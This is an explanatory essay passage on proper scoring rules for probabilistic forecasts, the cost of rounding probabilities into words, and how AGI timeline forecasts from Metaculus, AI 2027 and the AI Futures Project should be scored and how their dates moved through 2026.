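A scoring formula is of little use if forecasters can improve their scores by stating something they don't believe. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the one she states. By her own lights the event happens with probability p, and she then scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and she scores q². Her expected score is therefore:

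p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change p(1 − p) by choosing what to say. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so her expected score is lowest when she states the probability she believes.

The last line also shows how exaggeration worsens her expected score. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a score of 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she expects 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%, which takes no knowledge.

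A formula with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. The log score is proper too, since the expected value p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) is highest at q = p. Some formulas look reasonable but aren't proper. If a tournament scored the gap between q and o without squaring it, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so forecasters would tend to report certainty even when they weren't certain.

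The proof assumes that the forecaster wants a good expected score, but a prize for first place alone can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five independent questions each have an 80% chance of "yes". There is about a 33% chance that all five answers are "yes", and then a contestant who said 100% each time gets a perfect score of 0 and beats an honest contestant, who said 80% and scores 0.04. With many contestants, someone who exaggerated will often win. Fame for having predicted one dramatic event rewards exaggeration in much the same way.

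### Five questions, four of which come true

Suppose someone forecasts in January whether AI systems will reach each of five named results by 31 December. By the deadline, they have reached four of the five.

| What the forecaster said | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% each time | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 50% each time | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 99% each time | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 100% each time | 0.20 | infinite |
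| 95% for the four that happened, 30% for the other | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| "Likely, in time" | none | none |

For the forecaster who said 80% each time, each of the four hits adds 0.2² = 0.04 and the miss adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 0.80, so the average over the five predictions is 0.16. No other single number repeated five times would have scored better. The algebra is the same as before, with the actual frequency, 80%, in place of the belief.

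The forecaster who said 100% each time was right on four of five predictions. Her Brier score is better than that of someone who said 50% each time, but worse than that of someone who said 80%. By the log score she is last, and even someone who said 99% does worse than the one who said 50%. Which formula is fairer depends on how much harm a false certainty would do to whoever relied on it.

The forecaster who distinguished likely events from unlikely ones scored far better than any of those who gave every question the same probability. Statisticians can split the Brier score into parts that measure this ability and calibration separately.

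"Likely, in time" can't be scored as written, and assigning a number to "likely" solves only part of the problem. Kent treated "likely" as a synonym of "probable", so his table would turn it into 75% and give a Brier score of about 0.16. A seven-step list on which "likely" covers 57–71% would turn it into 64%, for a score of about 0.19. The larger difficulty is that "in time" sets no deadline. On 31 December the forecaster can claim the four events that happened as successes and say that the fifth hasn't happened yet. Nobody can ever enter a zero for the fifth event, so the record will contain only successes.

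### Skill is relative to a rival

A Brier score of 0.16 isn't good or bad in itself, because questions differ in difficulty. Skill compares the score with that of a baseline that answered the same questions:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A positive figure means the forecaster beat the baseline, zero means a tie, and a negative figure means the baseline was better. The forecaster who said 80% five times has a skill of 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36%, against "always 50%". Her skill against "always 80%" is zero, because her forecasts were the same. But "always 80%" is a fair baseline only if somebody could have known in January that about four in five such predictions come true. A grader who picks the baseline after seeing the results is using information the forecaster didn't have.

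Almost anyone can look good when forecasting rare events. Suppose a hundred questions ask whether some startling AI result will arrive within the month, and five of them resolve "yes". Someone who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecaster who scores 0.05 seems brilliant beside the second, but she has done slightly worse than the first, who needed to know only how often such results occur.

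In AI forecasting, whether a forecaster appears skilled can depend on whether the baseline is "no change" or "the trend continues". For example, the best score on a benchmark might be 60% and have been rising by two points a month, and the question might be whether it will pass 75% within a year. The "no change" baseline puts the probability at 5%. If the trend continues, the score will reach 84%, so a trend-follower might put the probability at 80%. Our forecaster says 70%, and the score does pass 75%. Her Brier score is 0.09, against 0.90 for "no change" and 0.04 for the trend, so her skill is 90% by the first baseline and −125% by the second. One question is too few to judge her by, but a whole record can have the same ambiguity. In a field that has been moving quickly, beating "no change" may show only that a forecaster noticed the movement.

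### What rounding costs

If forecasters can't tell a 70% chance from an 80% one, a word would do as well as a percentage. Friedman and colleagues tested whether they can, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The agency chose questions of interest to policymakers, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The study covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions. The project assigned some volunteers at random to teams and gave some an hour of training in probability. Each year it named the top 2% as superforecasters.

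The volunteers had answered in percentages. Friedman and colleagues made those answers coarser by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and moving every forecast to the middle of its bin. They matched the number of bins to the ways intelligence reports express doubt:

- two bins for phrases such as "we judge", which suggest only that something is more likely than not, so that every forecast becomes 25% or 75%;
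- three bins for low, moderate and high confidence, with midpoints of about 17%, 50% and 83%;
- seven bins for a list of probability words, once with equal widths and once with the Director of National Intelligence's 2015 boundaries, which make the outermost bins very narrow.

They then compared Brier scores before and after rounding. If a group's score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, rounding had made it 25% worse. They used the 380 questions as the units of analysis, rather than the 888,328 forecasts, because forecasts on the same question aren't independent.

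Rounding a perfectly calibrated forecast from p to q adds (q − p)² to its expected Brier score of p(1 − p). The same rounding error therefore worsens the score by a larger percentage when p is near 0 or 1, where p(1 − p) is small.

| Calibrated forecast | Loss with two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| 90% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 98% | 270% | 110% | 13% |

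The actual losses followed this pattern. Each cell below gives the mean over questions and then the median.

| Group | Brier score before rounding | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven bins, 2015 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 / 0.121 | 31% / 22% | 12% / 7% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 0.7% / 0.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 / 0.162 | 15% / 10% | 6% / 4% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.6% |
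| Trained, in teams | 0.136 / 0.100 | 49% / 30% | 18% / 11% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 0.8% / 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 / 0.032 | 562% / 142% | 236% / 55% | 40% / 10% | 6.1% / 1.7% |

The 562% is so large because superforecasters were often nearly certain and right, which gave them scores close to zero. Even a small addition to such a score is a large percentage increase. With two bins, a forecaster who is right every time still can't score below 0.0625, which is about twice the superforecasters' median of 0.032. The median loss of 142% is a better guide to a typical question.

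The right-hand column weakens the case for percentages as much as the left-hand columns strengthen it, because the official seven-word list reduced accuracy by less than 1% on average across all forecasters. But this calculation assumes that every reader knows the list and converts each word to the right midpoint, and Kent's board shows how differently readers can interpret the same word without a list. For most forecasters, then, a number is better than a carefully defined word mainly because readers can't misunderstand it. Superforecasters also lose some accuracy when they use the list, and anyone limited to "high confidence" loses a good deal.

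Friedman and colleagues checked whether easy questions had produced the result. They set apart 109,240 forecasts that were within five points of 0 or 100% and were made in the last two weeks before a question closed. They divided the rest by lead time into three groups of 259,696 each. The losses were broadly similar in every group. Differences in the questions' region or topic didn't explain the losses either.

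They also repeated the analysis with the log score, after changing forecasts of 0 and 100% to 1% and 99%, because a wrong forecast at either extreme would have received an infinite penalty. Those extreme forecasts made up 19% of the data. Rounding again made superforecasters less accurate in all seven bins. It made the other forecasters less accurate in the five middle bins, but improved their median log score by 7.5% in the two outermost bins. Many of them had been overconfident, and rounding 99% to 93% reduced the penalty for their worst errors. An ordinary forecaster's "99%" may therefore be less reliable than "almost certain".

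The useful amount of detail varied from person to person. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding forecasts no longer detectably reduced their accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins. The simplest of the statistical models implies between three and four for an otherwise average man who was not a superforecaster, although the test detects less detail in people who made fewer forecasts. Training and teamwork were associated with finer judgement, while education and numeracy made no clear difference once the model controlled for accuracy.

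The test has two weaknesses. The first is that no volunteer ever forecast in words, so the study compares numbers with rounded numbers. Friedman and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody can score "high confidence" without first deciding what number it stood for. The second is the rounding itself, which can improve a forecast by luck, as a forum writer points out in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* (niplav, 2023). This happens, for example, when rounding raises a forecast from 80% to 83% and the event occurs. Equal bins also group 96% with 99.99999%, although the odds are 24 to 1 for the first and ten million to 1 for the second.

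niplav proposes adding random noise to the odds instead and watching how quickly the score worsens. By that method the public forecasts on Metaculus were somewhat more precise than the Good Judgment Project's, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much worse counts as worse. The objection about luck has little force against the main finding, because lucky and unlucky roundings largely cancel out over hundreds of thousands of forecasts, as niplav accepts. The one about odds suggests that equal bins understate what precision is worth near 0 and 100%.

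### The case against numbers

Some critics deny that there is any probability to be precise about. John Stuart Mill held that probabilities "are of no real value" unless they come from large amounts of reliable data. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some matters there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability: "We simply do not know." His examples included the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, which are both similar to a question about AI in 2046.

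The tournament results count against Mill. The volunteers mostly had no large body of data on who would win a particular election or whether a particular dictator would fall, but rounding their numbers still lost information. The tournaments didn't test predictions about events decades ahead, like those in Keynes's examples.

A practical reply to Keynes is that a decision implies a probability even when the people making it refuse to state one. The ministry in the earlier example gains by preparing when the chance of X is above 20%. If it prepares, it is acting as though the chance were higher than that, and if it waits, as though it were lower. Friedman and colleagues make the same argument about foreign policy. The implied probability is only rough, though, and the argument doesn't show that anyone has good grounds for it.

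Kent wanted to keep one word, "possible," without odds. He thought analysts should use it, with no "distinctly" or "just" in front, when they could say only that an event was neither certain nor impossible. Readers would then know to make contingency plans. Such a prediction is vague, and Kent meant it as a warning rather than an estimate. He also saw that readers would stop noticing "possibles" if they met too many of little consequence.

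Other critics accept that analysts have some knowledge but fear that a number makes them seem to know more than they do. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The difference is small on a single question. If 70% is right, saying 60% raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22. niplav gives a clearer case of *false precision*, in which a hypothetical forecaster announces a 24.566% chance of a missile test. Events he calls 5% likely happen as often as events he calls 15% likely, so nearly all of his digits are meaningless, but they make his forecast look more carefully worked out than it is.

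The US National Intelligence Council gave the same reason for using words in 2007, saying that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether numbers have this effect on readers. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then compared responses to probabilities in words and in numbers in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, readers who get them should be more willing to support a proposed action, give more weight to the analyst's judgement whether it is favourable or unfavourable, or see less need for further information.

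When given numbers, the professionals and the online participants were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is good evidence against the fear that percentages lead officials to act rashly. It isn't evidence that participants made better decisions, because caution is a mistake when the action is worth taking, and a survey respondent doesn't face the consequences of delay.

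The same experiments also found that participants who had to state their own probabilities as numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. Asking for percentages may therefore lead the least accurate people to give the most extreme figures. Training may help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found, in a study with 1,894 participants, that two minutes of training significantly improved the judgements of national security officials. Public commentators on AI rarely receive training or have their predictions scored.

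### From 76 days to several decades

The forecasts in the tournament data had an average lead time of 76 days. A forecast made in late 2026 about the end of 2046 has a lead time of more than 7,300 days, nearly a hundred times as long. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't describe forecasts several years ahead. They found no sign that precision became worthless at longer lead times, but they were comparing weeks with months.

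Precise percentages may add less information to long-range forecasts. A volunteer forecasting an election two months away could read polls, look up how often incumbents lose and revise the number as news came in. Someone forecasting AGI for 2046 has no earlier arrivals of AGI to count, and much of the relevant research hasn't happened yet. The gains from precision were also largest for superforecasters, whom the project could identify because its questions resolved within the tournament. Identifying the best twenty-year forecasters in the same way would take at least twenty years.

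Friedman and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to medicine, law and climate science, even though results from one field don't carry over directly. They argue that probabilities are unusually hard to estimate in foreign policy, and that analysts in those other fields often have better data and a larger number of similar past cases to draw on. By contrast, forecasters answering AI questions decades out have fewer similar cases than the tournament volunteers did.

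AI questions with short lead times, however, are like short-term economic questions. Whether a model will score 90% on a named benchmark by next March and whether China's growth will exceed a certain rate next quarter both have a deadline a few months off, a published figure to settle them and a recent trend to start from. The tournament results give fair reason to expect percentages on such questions to carry more information than "likely", at least when they come from practised forecasters.

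Nobody has shown that the difference between a 30% and a 40% chance of AGI by 2046 reflects any knowledge. A percentage is still useful, however far off the date is, for the reason Kent discovered in 1951. Two researchers who both call AGI by 2046 "a serious possibility" may mean 20% and 80%, and unless they give their numbers, they can't find out that they disagree, let alone why.

A forecaster who worries about false precision can round to the nearest ten points and say how easily new evidence would change the figure. Two people might both say 40%, one after weighing a great deal of evidence on each side and the other after hardly looking. If a single surprising result next year would move the second person to 20% or 60%, her readers need to know that, and they can't learn it from either "40%" or "a serious possibility".

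## Scoring a range of years, and what a moving date means

Most forecasters who discuss AGI publish a year instead of a percentage, and "AGI by 2028" can mean several things. The forecaster may think there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by then, which makes 2028 her *median date*. She may think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2028 than in any other single year, which makes 2028 her *mode*. Or she may have written a story set in 2028 to show how AGI could arrive.

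An invented forecast that gives a probability for every period shows how far apart the median and the most likely year can be.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 9% | 47% |
| 2031 | 7% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 14% | 68% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% | 82% |
| After 2045, or never | 18% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2028, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2031, so the median is 2031. A newspaper that printed "AGI by 2028" would be quoting someone who thinks there is a 74% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year. The curve is lopsided because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take many decades. The forecaster can't give an average date, because part of the last 18% is the chance that AGI never arrives.

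Forecasts on Metaculus have the same shape. Its early AGI question, the one with the four tests, is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In a copy of the page from February 2025, the forecasters' combined probability was 25% by December 2025, 50% by October 2027 and 75% by March 2032. The 25% and 50% dates are 22 months apart, while the 50% and 75% dates are 53 months apart.

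### What the date in AI 2027 meant

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and far surpasses people within about a year. In November 2025 they explained in an added note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives those medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland.

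Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the story began and 2028 by publication, but the story kept its original date. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for general readers, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that changing the story's date would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

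The whole story is much less likely to come true than its date alone, because every other detail has to come true too. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AI systems develop. If the timing has a 20% chance of being right, and the goals have a 15% chance whatever the timing, there is a 3% chance that both are right.

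Lifland also explained why the authors didn't just write down the most likely event at each step. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. It probably won't happen in any particular month, but there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once in three years. A story that included only the most likely outcome for each month would therefore contain fewer extraordinary events than we should expect.

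In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. The AI Futures Project said that the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror had compared the old most likely year with a date from the group's new computer model. It said they had also treated that date as Kokotajlo's, although the website's default setting used Lifland's estimates. Kokotajlo had moved his date, but a fair comparison is between his old and new medians for AGI, which were 2028 and December 2030.

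The model's date also came from a single run on the website with every input at its middle value, which can give a different result from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs. Suppose AGI needs two inventions, each with an independent 50% chance of existing by 2030. A single run with middle values puts AGI in 2030, but the chance that both exist by then is only 25%.

Forecasters may adjust a model's results. In April 2025, two versions of the group's earlier model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the model being incomplete or resting on confused reasoning.

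### Scoring a range

Forecasters often reduce the whole curve to a range, such as an 80% range with 10% left over on each side. The *interval score* for such a range, where lower is better, is:

Score = width of the range + 10 × years by which the event misses it

The multiplier of 10 is 2 divided by 0.2, the probability assigned to years outside the range. For a 50% range, it would be 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4.

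| 80% range | Event in 2031 | Event in 2040 | Event in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2035 | 8 | 8 + 10 × 5 = 58 | 8 + 10 × 45 = 458 |
| 2027–2075 | 48 | 48 | 48 + 10 × 5 = 98 |

If the event comes in 2031, both ranges contain it, and the narrow one scores far better because it is more precise. The two ranges tie if the event comes in 2039. If it comes in 2040, the narrow range misses by five years and scores worse.

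This score is proper, like the Brier score. If a forecaster ends her range a year later, she adds one point to her penalty either way, but removes ten if the event comes after that year. She should therefore keep extending the range until she thinks the chance of a later arrival has fallen to 10%. She should choose the start of the range by the same reasoning.

An event that never happens has no year to put into the formula, so the grader needs a cut-off. If the rules treat "never" as 2100, the narrow range scores 658 and the wide one 298. The grader may also have to wait a long time, but can start sooner if the forecaster publishes the full curve. Each running total in the invented forecast gives a probability for a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, and the grader can use the Brier score to grade one of these every New Year. The answers aren't independent,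 because a late arrival makes the forecaster look overconfident several years in a row.

Readers judge ranges differently from the interval score. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to choose between estimates after seeing the right answer. One item concerned US federal spending on education in 1987, which was $22.5 billion. Most people preferred an estimate of $18–20 billion, which is wrong, to one of $20–40 billion, which is correct. Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, in which people accept a near miss to get a narrower estimate.

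The preference may be sensible. If both estimates were 80% ranges, the narrow one would score 2 + 10 × 2.5 = 27 and the wide one would win with the lower score of 20. If they were 50% ranges, the narrow one would score 12 and win easily. The estimates came with no stated confidence, so people could reasonably treat them as loose guesses. A forecaster who publishes "2027–2035" without a percentage benefits from the same leniency, because nobody can tell how serious a miss would be.

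If audiences like narrow ranges, forecasters who want attention have a reason to publish them. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against narrow ranges because experts have disagreed for years without settling the matter. He wants most people to hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science is 2038, but Ord can't rule out its arriving within nine months.

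The AI Futures Project reports that one of its members, Brendan Halstead, made a similar correction in August 2026. The group's model gave a 70% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His range is now wider, so its interval score will be slightly worse if AI automates coding early and much better if it doesn't.

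### What two quiet years show

Suppose two people forecast the same event at the start of 2027. One forecaster's median date is the end of 2028, and the other's is the end of 2050. At the end of 2028, the event hasn't happened. This doesn't show that the first forecaster was wrong, because she gave a 50% chance to this outcome.

To measure how much the two years show, assume that each forecaster believes in a constant yearly chance. This means that as long as the event hasn't happened, it is equally likely to happen in any coming year. For a forecaster whose median is m years away:

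Probability of no event after t years = 2^(−t/m)

The yearly chance is about 29% for the first forecaster and 2.8% for the second.

| After two years | Median 2 years away | Median 24 years away | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 50% | 94.4% | the later date, by a factor of 1.9 |
| The event has happened | 50% | 5.6% | the earlier date, by a factor of 8.9 |

A reader who trusted the two forecasters equally at the start should now give the first a 35% chance of being right and the second 65%. If the event had happened, those chances should have been 90% and 10%. It would take nearly seven years without the event to favour the second forecaster as strongly as its arrival within two years would favour the first. People who scoff after each year without the event therefore have some evidence on their side, but each year adds only a little.

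These figures depend on the assumption that the chance is the same every year, and few AI forecasters think it is. Many expect it to rise as companies build larger data centres and AI speeds up research. If the first forecaster had given a 90% chance of the event within two years, its absence would count against her by a factor of 9.4 instead of 1.9. If the second had given those two years only a 0.1% chance instead of 5.6%, an arrival would count against him by a factor of 500. A median alone doesn't show how much a year without the event should count.

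### Why an honest date moves

Suppose a forecaster thinks that in any year before AGI arrives, the chance of its arriving is the same, and her median arrival date is ten years away. In January 2027 she will give the start of 2037 as her date, and a year later, if AGI hasn't arrived, she will give the start of 2038. If it still hasn't arrived by 2037, her critics can point to ten years of forecasts that AGI is ten years away. But her first forecast gave that outcome a 50% chance. Her date moves by one year per year because the years that have passed without AGI are no longer possible arrival dates.

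The probability that AGI arrives by a fixed deadline behaves differently. In January 2027 this forecaster gives a 50% chance by the end of 2036. After five years without AGI, she gives 29% for the same deadline. That fall may look like a predictable drift, but in 2027 she also thought there was a 29% chance that AGI would arrive in those five years, which would raise her probability to 100%. The average of the two possibilities is:

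0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 29% = 50%

So in 2027 she couldn't expect her probability to rise or fall. The same holds for any forecaster whose beliefs are consistent. Someone who expects to give a higher probability next year for the same event and deadline already has a reason to give the higher figure today. A forecaster is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence if her probability for a fixed deadline keeps moving in one direction and an onlooker can predict the next move.

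A median date can also move by much more than a year per year without the forecaster making a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two people in the earlier example are equally likely to be right, so she averages their curves. Her median is about 5.5 years away. Two years then pass in which the only new evidence is that AGI hasn't arrived. She gives more weight to the slower forecast, and her median is now about 10 years away, so the date has moved back six and a half years in two.

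The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expected the uncertainty in its forecasts to shrink on average as data came in. But if AI seemed to be arriving later, the group might become less certain, because its probability would spread over more distant years.

### The Metaculus date

The Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" has moved both earlier and later since 2023. In July 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a date about 25 years earlier than the one Metaculus had shown in early 2020.

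| When | Median date | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 2.7 years |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 years |

Over the 36 months in the table, the date moved 31 months later. It would have moved 36 months for a forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance, so the crowd behaved much like someone who thinks weakly general AI is always about two years away. In the last 11 months, however, the date moved 16 months later. Waiting explains 11 of those months if the yearly chance is constant, and perhaps all 16 if the curve was as lopsided as it had been in February 2025.

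The February 2025 forecast allows a better test, because its quartiles are still available. By June 2026, sixteen months had passed, and the earliest dates on the curve were no longer possible. If we remove that part of the curve and draw straight lines between the three published dates, the new median is in about 2030. The Metaculus median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. It had moved eight months later, but the passage of time alone would have moved it more than two years later. So although the date moved later, the forecasters seem, on balance, to have treated the news of those months as a reason to expect weakly general AI sooner.

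The upper end of the range is consistent with that. In February 2025 the crowd gave a 75% chance by March 2032, and the range shown in June 2026 also ended in March 2032. If the site was still showing the middle half of the forecasts, the crowd's probability for that deadline had not changed. The date for the stricter question, which includes the two-hour conversation test, moved three months in seventeen months, from July 2032 in February 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026.

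A crowd's forecast can also shift without anyone changing their mind. The number of people forecasting weakly general AI rose from 1,523 in February 2025 to about 1,800 in July 2026, and the newcomers may have held different views from the earlier forecasters. Some forecasters may choose a late date only because they doubt that any company will bother to run the tests.

The fall of about 25 years between early 2020 and July 2023 is harder to defend. The passage of time alone should have made the date later, so the forecasters must have greatly raised their probability for every deadline in the 2020s and 2030s. They may have reasoned well if they did so in jumps after surprising new systems, but if the date crept earlier month after month, they could have noticed the pattern and moved it further at once. We can't tell which happened from the endpoints alone.

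### The AI Futures dates through 2026

AI 2027's forecasters revised their dates several times in 2026, and they gave dates for three different events. An *automated coder* is AI so valuable for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that a company would rather use without human researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They use "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

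| Event | Forecaster | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Kokotajlo | 2028 (April 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) |
| AGI | Lifland | 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 (January 2026) |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | late 2029 (start of 2026) | mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Automated coder | Lifland | early 2032 (start of 2026) | mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | end of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |
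| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | about 2030 (before November 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

Kokotajlo's December 2030 date is for AGI and his 2027 date is for an AI researcher, so the gap of more than three years between them doesn't measure how far his forecast moved. The median forecasts for AGI did also move earlier, by about a year and a half in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, the forecasters' estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

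Part of April's change came from new measurements. METR's time horizons had been doubling faster than the group assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder, from completing tasks of three working years at an 80% success rate to completing tasks of one year at that rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling every four months, that reduction alone brings the date about six months closer. The new requirement may be more accurate, but he based it on his judgement of a model rather than a measured increase in speed.

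In August the AI Futures Project changed the question it was forecasting, announcing that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The project had not been clear about this before, and some of its forecasters had already assumed it. If a forecaster had previously allowed for delays, leaving them out makes the date earlier even without any news about AI.

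The November revision was the largest. It followed an investigation inside Anthropic by METR, which estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of the group's model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

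A forecaster who sees something she thought very unlikely should sometimes change her mind a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a 5% chance to a "fast" world, where such a speed-up has a 50% chance of appearing by November, and a 95% chance to a "slow" world, where it has a 1% chance. Her overall chance of seeing it is about 3.5%. If she does see it, her probability of the fast world rises from 5% to 72%. But if METR's estimate is unreliable enough that it had a 5% chance of showing such a speed-up even in the slow world, her probability rises only to 34%. How much she should revise her view therefore depends heavily on how much she trusts the measurement.

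This one warrants caution. METR's range is wide, and Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, with slower growth from June to October. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they describe.

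Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who summarised METR's report, accepts the direction of the revision but thinks it came late. He writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of these changes look like people "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. In effect, he is accusing the forecasters of predictable drift. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

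Lifland's earlier record gives it some support. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median for AGI or something close to it moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. All five changes made the date earlier, even though time passing without AGI pushes a forecast later. In 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. His median then moved later, to 2033 and then 2035, before moving earlier again in 2026. Anyone who expected the dates to keep getting earlier would have been wrong for most of 2025.

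Kokotajlo's dates show no steady drift either. His median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, which means that new evidence kept offsetting the delay he would otherwise have added as time passed without AGI. The median then rose by about three and a half years within a year, and had fallen most of the way back by November 2026. The probability he gave to AGI before 2028 must therefore have started near 50%, fallen well below it and risen again. These reversals suggest that his forecast is sensitive to each new piece of evidence, and readers who plan around it should expect more of them.

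His older dates aren't all comparable. The 2030 he gave in November 2020 was for a "point of no return", and one of his 2027 dates was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, from which the AI Futures Project had to infer a median of 2070. Assuming a constant yearly chance would have given 2061.

The November forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and his colleagues also urge companies to pause or slow down. If the companies do so and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be void, not wrong. Graders will need a rule for how much slowing counts, and the pauses AI companies have already announced could make it hard to agree on one.

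### Current dates and the events they belong to

The most recent published dates cover at least six events.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the same condition |
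| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, by four tests | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, by stricter tests | Median October 2032 |
| Ord, August 2026 | AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

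The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the experts will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They gave that an 80% chance, so their implied chance of it happening by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and their unconditional median is later. The 40% is approximate because the institute took the median answer to each question separately.

A constant yearly chance of about 2.2% closely reproduces the panel's answers. It gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, a conditional median of about 2050 and an unconditional median of about 2058. The experts probably don't think in terms of a constant yearly chance, and some may expect AGI either soon or not for a very long time. Their record over the last eighteen months is also relevant. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that AI experts expected slower progress than occurred.

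The constant chance shows how such a date should move. If the institute repeats the survey in 2036, with no AGI and no relevant news by then, the conditional median should be about 2058 and the unconditional one about 2068. The conditional date moves more slowly because it can never pass 2100. The chance of AGI before 2100 should fall from 80% to about 75%. If the panel still answers 2050 at that point, its experts will have become more optimistic about the speed of AI progress.

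## Checking a long forecast by its intermediate steps

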